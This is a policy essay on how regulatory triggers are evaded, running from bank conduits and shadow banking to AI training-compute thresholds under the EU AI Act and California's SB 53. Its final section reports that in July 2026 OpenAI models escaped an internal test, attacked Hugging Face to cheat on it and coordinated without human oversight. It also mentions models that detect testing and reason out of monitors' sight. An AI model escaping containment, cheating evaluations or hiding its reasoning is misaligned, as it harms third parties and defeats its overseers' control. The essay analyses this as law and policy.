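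The Act also lists exceptions, one of which names a single trust company in Kansas City. Another covers industrial loan companies in certain states, the successors of the small lenders that Congress had wanted to leave out in 1966. These companies qualified if they kept their assets under $100 million or did not accept "demand deposits". The drafters did not repeat the main definition's broader wording in this exception, so an industrial loan company could offer NOW accounts and remain exempt, much as a nonbank bank could before 1987.

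In 1987 the industrial loan industry had $4.2 billion in assets. By 2007 it had $270 billion, and Merrill Lynch owned the largest company, with $78 billion. Most of the growth came from securities firms moving their clients' spare cash into insured deposits. Politicians paid more attention when Wal-Mart applied to open such a company in 2005. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) received about 13,800 comment letters, most of them opposed. The FDIC then froze applications for six months from July 2006, according to *A bank by any other name*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Wal-Mart withdrew in March 2007.

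The exception shrank again after the financial crisis, when several of the largest companies closed or became ordinary banks. GAO's 2012 report *Bank Holding Company Act* counted 57 exempt institutions other than savings and loan associations. Together they held less than 1% of the banking system's assets. So the 1987 trigger has held fairly well, although for twenty years one exception let a large amount of banking happen outside it.

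### A conduit, step by step

The next episode involved companies that were clearly banks. They were trying to reduce the capital they had to hold, and many did so by setting up conduits, separate companies that only hold financial assets. Acharya and colleagues describe how conduits worked.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of ordinary business loans that borrowers will repay over three to five years. If it keeps them on its balance sheet, the regulator requires capital of about 8%, or $80 million. Instead, the bank sets up a conduit, which buys the loans. The conduit raises the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt secured by the loans, mostly to money market funds. The paper falls due within thirty days, and for years the conduit keeps selling new paper to repay the old.

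Like a bank, the conduit now funds long loans with money that investors can take back within weeks. Investors in its commercial paper have no deposit insurance, so the bank guarantees that it will repay them if the conduit can't sell new paper.

The capital charge depended on the type of guarantee. Under a *credit guarantee*, the bank pays whatever has happened to the loans. Regulators treated this as if the bank had kept the loans and charged the full $80 million. Under a *liquidity guarantee*, the bank pays only if the loans are not in default. In principle this covers a temporary shortage of buyers and leaves investors with the risk of bad loans, so American regulators required no capital for it at first. From 2004 they counted 10% of the guaranteed amount when calculating the charge.

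| How the bank supports $1 billion of loans | Capital required in the United States |
|---|---|
| Keeps them on its balance sheet | $80 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $80 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before the 2004 rule | None |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, under the 2004 rule | $8 million |

Banks then wrote liquidity guarantees that protected investors nearly as well as credit guarantees but required a tenth of the capital or less. The contracts defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as a fall in the loans' credit rating below investment grade or a rise in late payments past a set level. Rating agencies usually gave plenty of warning before a downgrade of that size, and half of the outstanding paper fell due within 28 days. Investors who heard bad news could therefore refuse to buy again, and the bank would have to repay them before the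 loans counted as in default.

Acharya and colleagues estimate that avoiding an 8% capital requirement saved a bank about 0.4% of the assets a year, based on their assumptions about the cost of shareholders' money. For the $1 billion conduit, that is $4 million. The few banks that disclosed their conduit fees earned about 0.1%, or $1 million. With full capital, the bank would have lost about $3 million a year on the arrangement, so it would have had little apparent reason to enter into it.

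### How banks got round the consolidation rule of 2003

Regulators had a chance to stop this before the crisis. Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, had hidden its debts in vehicles that resembled conduits. In response, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, issued a rule in 2003 that required banks to consolidate their conduits, or report the conduits' assets as their own.

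That would have raised capital requirements, but in July 2004 the banking regulators permanently allowed banks to leave these assets out when calculating capital relative to risk. Banks still faced a second test, which compared capital with total assets and did count consolidated conduits. But the accounting rule assigned a conduit to whoever bore its *expected* loss, the chance of default multiplied by the loss if it happened. Defaults had been rare, so the expected loss on highly rated assets was tiny. Banks sold it to outsiders as "expected loss notes", which by one industry estimate amounted to 0.1% of a conduit's assets. At that rate, an investor who took on about $1 million of risk would have moved the whole $1 billion conduit off the bank's books.

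The bank still bore nearly all the loss in a real crisis. Citibank restructured two large conduits in this way and reported less than $1 billion of about $93 billion in conduit assets on its balance sheet. The drafters of the accounting rule had tried to follow economic risk instead of legal form, but banks could sell the part of the risk that the rule measured and keep the rest.

### Who used conduits, and who bore the losses

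Outstanding asset-backed commercial paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. To find out why, Acharya and colleagues combined Moody's rating reports from 2001 to 2009 on 938 conduits, effectively all that existed, with the accounts of 126 large American and European banks. At the start of 2007, commercial banks sponsored 74% of this commercial paper, and liquidity guarantees covered 61% of it. Citigroup's conduits were about as large as its regulatory capital, and ABN Amro's were more than twice the size of its own regulatory capital.

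If banks used conduits to save capital, those with the least capital should have used them most. The researchers compared each bank's conduit exposure with its capital, allowing for fixed differences between banks and for changes common to each year. When a bank's ratio of equity to total assets rose by one standard deviation, its liquidity-guaranteed paper as a share of equity fell by about 10 percentage points, or 40% of the average. They found no significant relation between conduit exposure and the regulatory capital ratio. They had expected a weak one at most, because conduits were meant to keep that ratio looking healthy.

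That explanation is reasonable, but it makes their theory compatible with either result for the regulatory ratio. Two other comparisons are more persuasive. Conduits with credit guarantees offered investors almost the same protection but saved no capital, and the researchers found no link between these conduits and a bank's equity. Spain and Portugal required full capital for assets in conduits, and none of their banks sponsored any. The growth of the market also stalled in 2001, when FASB began its review, and resumed in late 2004, after the regulators' exemption. An earlier draft by Acharya and colleagues calls regulatory arbitrage, their term for this saving of capital, "the main motive" for setting up conduits. The published article calls it "an important motive", and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

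The run came on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest investors demanded on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December the market had shrunk to $833 billion. Conduits with weaker guarantees had the most trouble selling new paper.

By the end of 2008, investors had got their money back on 97.5% of the commercial paper outstanding at the start of the crisis. No investor with a credit or liquidity guarantee suffered a default. Banks bore most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimated at $68 billion if the assets lost 5% of their value and $204 billion if they lost 15%. Outside investors would have lost only $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. These estimates are rough because banks did not publish their actual loss rates. The German bank Sachsen Landesbank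 would have needed capital worth 80% of its equity to support its conduits properly. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a rescue by 17 August 2007.

The researchers concede that full capital charges would not have covered every loss, but they think the charges would have discouraged banks from setting up most of the conduits in the first place.

### The wider shadow banking system

Conduits were one part of what economists call shadow banking. The standard description, in *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010), is that shadow banks turn short-term funding into long-term credit without access to central bank money or government guarantees. They include finance companies and structured investment vehicles, which are like conduits but have weaker guarantees. Acharya and colleagues cite the same researchers' estimate that the system grew from almost nothing in 1980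 to between $15 trillion and $20 trillion by 2008. Pozsar and colleagues say the credit it supplied helped push up property prices before the crisis.

These institutions are fragile because they lack public support. They are also closely tied to regulated banks and insurers, as Adrian and Ashcraft point out in *Shadow banking*, a later review of the research. For conduits, the tie was a signed contract. So when a run starts outside the banking system, banks and eventually taxpayers may still have to pay for it.

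### Repairs after the crisis

FASB replaced its expected-loss calculation in 2009. Under the new rule, a bank consolidates a conduit if the bank directs the activities that matter most to the conduit's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits. Selling a thin slice of expected loss no longer changes whether the bank must consolidate, although accountants must now judge what is "significant". In January 2010 American regulators also withdrew the exclusion they had granted in 2004.

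The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, addressed the guarantees directly in its liquidity coverage ratio. The ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. The bank must assume that investors will not renew any of a conduit's paper that falls due in that time. For the $1 billion conduit with thirty-day paper, the bank needs up to $1 billion of liquid assets, where it once needed none. The requirement depends on the risk of a run, whether the guarantee is written as credit or liquidity support.

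### Designating companies by the danger they pose

None of these changes brought other kinds of financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The insurer AIG, for example, was not a bank holding company but needed a government rescue in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, and let it place individual nonbank companies under Federal Reserve supervision. The Council can do this if a company's financial distress, or the nature, size or mix of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. The test does not depend on whether the company takes deposits or makes any particular kind of loan.

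This is purpose-based drafting, but it still includes a trigger, since a company generally has to earn at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85% of its assets in them. Congress also prevented large bank holding companies that had taken rescue money from escaping supervision merely by giving up their banks. Some writers have proposed that AI law similarly focus on the company.

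The Council designated AIG, General Electric's finance arm GE Capital, and the insurer Prudential in 2013, followed by MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled its designation for two main reasons. The Council had promised in its own guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but with MetLife it assumed the distress and assessed only the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. It had also refused to consider what regulation would cost the company. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018 under a new administration.

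In *Dimension* the Federal Reserve lost because its statute was too specific to cover what it wanted to regulate. The Council had a broad enough statute but lost on its reasoning in a single case. A regulator with a purpose-based power has to justify its decision for every company, against well-funded opponents, and needs a government willing to defend the result. By October 2018 the Council had released the other three companies as well. GE Capital's release was arguably a success. The company had sold more than half of its assets and relied much less on short-term funding, which made it less dangerous in a way that merely relabelling deposits could not.

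### Growth that had other causes

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, reported in December 2025 that nonbank financial institutions held about $257 trillion at the end of 2024, roughly half of the world's financial assets. The sector had grown about twice as fast as banks during the year. The total includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, many of which don't fund themselves like banks and would exist under any banking law, so it doesn't measure avoidance of bank regulation. The Board's narrower measure, which covers activities with bank-like risks, comes to less than a third of the total.

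Even the bank-like part of shadow banking has other causes. Large companies and investment funds hold far more cash than deposit insurance covers (before 2008, $100,000 per depositor at each bank). A treasurer with $500 million to keep safe for a month may well prefer short-term debt backed by good assets to an uninsured deposit. According to a New York Fed summary, Pozsar and colleagues think post-crisis reforms did little to address the tendency of these cash pools to form outside banks. Computers and competition for savings had also pushed banks into new businesses in the 1960s, before the first nonbank banks appeared.

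So the case that firms were avoiding regulation has to rest on particular arrangements. It is strong for companies that closed a bank's business lending to escape the legal definition of a bank, and for banks that sold expected loss notes to take assets off their balance sheets. It is much weaker for the growth of nonbank finance as a whole, though regulation still affects that growth at the margin. Pozsar and colleagues expected stricter capital and liquidity rules for banks to "increase the returns to shadow banking activity", because each new cost inside the banking system makes it more profitable to do the same business outside.

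## AI duties that begin at a training-compute threshold

Banks could work out in advance which kind of guarantee would spare them a capital charge. AI developers can do a similar calculation, because several laws identify the most capable models by how much computation was used to train them. But developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same amount of computation.

### The thresholds in Europe and the United States

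The EU AI Act puts extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". The provider must evaluate and secure the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. A model belongs in this class under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators presume it has once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. It can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law.

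The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer that deploys such a model must publish a report about it. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. SB 53 has no procedure for a developer to argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt, or for covering a dangerous model trained with less compute.

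Legislators acknowledged in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need additional legislation.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI. New York's RAISE Act uses the same training-compute threshold of 10²⁶.

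### Working out a model's training compute

A developer can estimate training compute for most language models with one line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model makes a prediction using about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes roughly four more per weight.

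The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's training compute is almost four times the European threshold but well under half the Californian one. European regulators would therefore presume that the model has systemic risk, while under SB 53 it is not a frontier model.

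Meta could choose the model's size and the number of training tokens before training began. If it had stopped at 4 trillion tokens, training compute would have been about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, but the model would have been weaker. Thresholds are less effective against techniques that reduce the counted compute without weakening the model.

### Four ways to get more from less counted compute

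*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four such techniques and tests them against the AI Act, a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 came later, and its wording resolves some of the problems the paper identifies.

#### Fine-tuning

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later trains it further with another 4 × 10²⁵. Neither run crosses 10²⁶, but together they do. The executive order left it unclear whether the second run counted. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already over the threshold. SB 53 adds the two runs together. The AI Act very probably does too, since its Recital 111 lists fine-tuning among the activities that count.

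Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning toward the threshold only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1%, and one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many for a regulator to follow. The 15% figure comes from published data on how a model's prediction error falls as training grows. The error varies by about 1% by chance, so a 2% improvement is probably real, and achieving it takes about 14.4% more compute.

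A rule based on general prediction error would be easy to apply, but that may be the wrong measure. A small amount of well-chosen training can greatly improve performance on particular tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves quote a finding that one method drastically improved performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

Fine-tuning also raises the question of who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modifier generally becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the European threshold. Few companies that adapt a model for their customers will use nearly that much compute.

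SB 53 may leave a gap when unrelated companies each do part of a model's training. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and an unrelated company downloads it and adds another 6 × 10²⁵. The finished model seems to be a frontier model, with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. But neither company alone used enough to meet the threshold, so on a literal reading neither owes the duties. A court might well read the definition more broadly.

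#### Distillation and other reuse

A developer can also use one model to train another. Suppose it trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and never sells it. The teacher generates training examples for a student model, which the developer trains with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and puts on the market. Pistillo and Villalobos call the hidden teacher "incognito".

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing the work of earlier systems can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to a factor of ten. Some of their evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a system that learned from trained teachers needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch. Researchers who reused an earlier system's work saved a factor of 10 to 15 in matching that system and 2 to 5 in surpassing it. For language models, Pistillo and Villalobos rely heavily on students much smaller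 than their teachers, such as one 7.5 times smaller than BERT.

Ten times is probably too high as a general figure for how much distillation reduces training compute. A student model with a tenth of its teacher's weights doesn't necessarily have all the teacher's abilities. In the paper's only plotted comparison of distilled and ordinary language models at equal performance, distillation saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5. The paper acknowledges that the experiments behind its estimates were not designed to measure such savings.

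The AI Act does not address reuse directly, but Recital 111 counts compute used to generate synthetic data. The compute a teacher model uses to write a student model's training examples should therefore count. The much larger amount used to train the teacher probably doesn't count.

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation either. The student is a new model, and it would be hard to call it a "material modification" of the teacher. But California's definition depends on training, so the teacher is a frontier model even if the developer never sells it. The developer would still have duties concerning the teacher, but the student, which the public uses, would fall outside the definition.

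To address this, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a similar rule, which would cover a distilled model whenever the model it was distilled from is over the threshold. Alternatively, they suggest dividing the threshold by ten for models that developers build by reusing other models.

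#### Model expansion

In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds new, untrained weights to it, and continues training. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. The studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected report savings of 20% to 76%.

A developer that would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model from scratch might therefore need only 8 × 10²⁵, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 adjusts for this reduction. If a developer merely splits the work, so that the first model and its expansion are each under the threshold but exceed it together, both laws probably count both stages, the AI Act through the word "cumulative" and SB 53 through "other material modifications".

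To account for the compute that model expansion saves, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁵, or even 2 × 10²⁵. But every improvement in training methods affects a threshold in the same way, so a legislature that set a special threshold for one technique would soon need to set others.

#### More computation at the time of use

Many models, such as OpenAI's o1, give better answers when they reason for longer. A developer can also have a model produce many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request makes up for about 100 times less training compute. Beyond that the benefit usually levels off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

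By one estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations normally uses about 10¹¹ operations per request. If the developer allows 10¹⁴ per request, the model could perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁶. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 counts the operations used to answer requests toward its training-compute threshold.

Developers pay for the extra compute again with every request, which limits how much they will use. This cost matters a good deal for a chatbot with millions of users, but much less for a few valuable tasks, such as finding a flaw in important software.

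Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total. But the developer may not know the amount before training, and a customer who has the weights can increase it later. A rule that counted this compute would lose much of the early certainty that makes compute thresholds attractive.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
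|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None, but it splits the total between runs | Probably counted | Counted |
| Distillation and other reuse | Up to about 10 times | Teacher's training probably not counted | Not mentioned |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Both stages probably counted, saving ignored | Both stages probably counted, saving ignored |
| More compute at the time of use | About 100 times, more in mathematics and coding | Not counted | Not counted |

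Developers could use these four techniques to escape a threshold, but Pistillo and Villalobos don't identify any developer that has done so. All four also have ordinary commercial uses. A distilled model, for instance, is cheaper to run.

### Claude models under the Californian threshold

By late 2026, developers could train a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations without deliberately trying to stay below that number. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year were under this figure, many of them considerably, and that some of the models under it had advanced the frontier.

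SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward training compute, so it matters whether Anthropic did too. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic clarified that it did. If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are apparently not "frontier models" under SB 53. This inference from the Act's wording assumes that Anthropic's total includes everything the Act would count.

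On that reading, Anthropic has no duty under SB 53 to publish a transparency report when it deploys one of these models, though it publishes detailed reports on its models anyway. The company may still be a frontier developer, because the Act applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did use more than 10²⁶ operations.

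This looks like drift rather than deliberate avoidance. Anthropic volunteered the figure and had been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. A company trying to stay outside the law would be unlikely to do either.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold, saying it could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models are at roughly 10²⁷, about a hundred times above the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, since some leading models are less than ten times above 10²⁵, if they exceed it at all. The worry about smaller developers is still reasonable,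 though a revenue test like SB 53's could spare them the heavier duties.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10²⁶. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But developers use a lot of it to run experiments and produce training data, and much of that isn't counted toward any one model's total.

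### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training methods become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years and 4.6 × 10²³ in three.

California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. At the same rate of improvement, a developer in early December 2026 could match what 10²⁶ operations achieved at the signing with about 1.2 × 10²⁵, roughly an eighth as many.

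At sixfold a year, a tenfold gain takes a little over fifteen months. If California lowered its threshold to 10²⁵ in January 2027, the law would cover models of about the same ability as it did when the governor signed the Act. The state would need to lower the threshold tenfold again by the spring of 2028 to keep covering them. The true rate could be quite different from sixfold, and it surely varies between tasks, but even at threefold a year the threshold would need a tenfold cut in about two years.

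These gains are as large as those from the special techniques. A developer that keeps up with the field for fifteen months gets the same tenfold reduction that Pistillo and Villalobos attribute to distillation, without trying to avoid a rule.

The European Commission can respond by changing its compute threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition that sets its threshold, but only the legislature can change it. But because computing gets cheaper over time, each reduction in a threshold brings in more developers, including many whose models are well behind the frontier.

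Pistillo and Villalobos quote, in a footnote, an early draft of SB 1047 that covered a model if its training compute was large enough that people could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The number of operations would have fallen automatically as methods improved. But developers would have had to predict a model's benchmark results to find out whether the law applied, and benchmarks go out of date. The final bill used a fixed number of operations.

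### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure closer to what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of four means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better for both.

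Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 on the company's own test data, and Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

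A loss limit would solve much of the problem of drift. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train may produce a better model while staying under a compute threshold. That model will still predict text better, so its loss will be closer to the limit however little compute it took.

But loss is difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to guess, which by itself makes Anthropic's loss per token look lower. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts could fix this.

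Kaplan's objections are harder to meet. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. 机器之心 gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
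| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

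The relation between loss and ability also seems to change over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. According to 机器之心, the capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

Kaplan also objects that a loss limit is easy to game. A developer could change how it ends the pretraining run, or train the model partly towards some other goal, so that the model predicts text worse but performs just as well after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by making it worse. A developer that wanted a lower score on a broad capability index, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training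 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also consider perplexity gameable, and note that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be terrible at predicting ordinary English. They still think the proposal would be good, though less good than other ways to slow development.

Kaplan thinks a loss limit would push laboratories towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. If one of the thousands of training tasks rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training will reinforce it. He also reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

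That evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers only four models, and the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. The prediction about incentives is more convincing than the claim about safety. Laboratories had already moved towards reinforcement learning without any limit on pretraining, and a limit would give them another reason to continue.

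### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute only a crude proxy for danger, but they defend it as a first filter for finding the models that regulators and developers should examine more closely. A filter that misclassifies some models can still be useful if it is easy to apply, available early and hard to dispute.

Compute works well as a trigger partly because developers must allocate the computing resources for a large training run in advance. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, a provider can therefore know before training is complete whether it will cross the threshold. Pretraining loss and capability test results are available only once there is a model. A high compute threshold also keeps the number of developers covered manageable. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10²⁵ operations.

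The harm done by a compute threshold's errors depends on the rest of the law. In the EU, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold should not be covered, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. Staying slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP therefore does not guarantee that a provider avoids the obligations. But the Commission must first find out about the model, and a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify it.

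The defence works less well for SB 53, because training compute determines whether a model counts as a frontier model. Under the Act, the state cannot treat a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, even if tests show that it is more dangerous than models above the threshold. The state may not hear about the danger either, because the Act encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

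## AI duties that begin at deployment, and models used inside the company

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal test of their hacking skills. They reached the open internet and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Within days Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes.

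OpenAI made the attack public itself, though SB 53 apparently didn't require it to tell anyone. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in California's view, the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI owed no public report on the models beforehand because the test was internal, but that doesn't explain why it had no duty to report the attack.

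### Reading SB 53 against the break-in

If both models were above the Act's compute threshold, OpenAI would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deployed them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a model so that it can use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. OpenAI's own staff are not a third party, and although Hugging Face is one, OpenAI never gave it the models to use.

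The definition also leaves out access that a developer gives to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. If OpenAI had hired an outside firm to run the same test, that would not have counted as deployment either. The exception is sensible because without it, a developer would have to publish its safety findings before independent testers could help produce them.

The duty to report a "critical safety incident" doesn't depend on deployment, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The difficulty is what counts as an incident.

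| Type of critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or injury | The models attacked another company, and there were no reports of injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | The harm was nowhere near the required scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reports of injury |
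| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The definition of catastrophic risk nearly describes what happened. It includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, and it covers risks from development as well as deployment. But it only covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that broke into a company and caused $20 million in losses would fall far below the damage threshold.

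Deceiving the developer is the only type of incident that requires no actual harm. The Act excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but a test of hacking skills is not obviously designed to find out whether a model will deceive its developer. OpenAI staff later said the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. It is debatable whether that amounted to deceiving OpenAI, and whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Act tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, so the state could have argued for a broader reading. The Federal Reserve lost in the Supreme Court when it stretched the definition of a bank, but the wording of that definition was much less flexible.

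Under the Act's whistleblower provisions, unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. The reporting provisions leave out property damage. The broader definition would not clearly have covered the July attack either, because it concerns unauthorised access to a model's weights, not attacks by the model on others.

SB 53's compute definition uses the words "was trained", so a model that misbehaves partway through a training run, before its total compute passes the threshold, may not yet count as a frontier model.

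### The provisions on internal use

SB 53 regulates internal use mostly through documents that the developer writes. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

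The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

Under these provisions, the state would learn how OpenAI assessed its risks, but a quarterly summary is a poor way to learn about a break-in. The Act doesn't define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a test counts. A summary of "any assessment" also can cover only the risks the developer chose to assess.

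A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Poor containment that violates the framework could therefore break the law even if the resulting incident were not reportable.

### OpenAI's request and California's response

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for governments to make AI companies disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

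OpenAI wanted the Act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It described such incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

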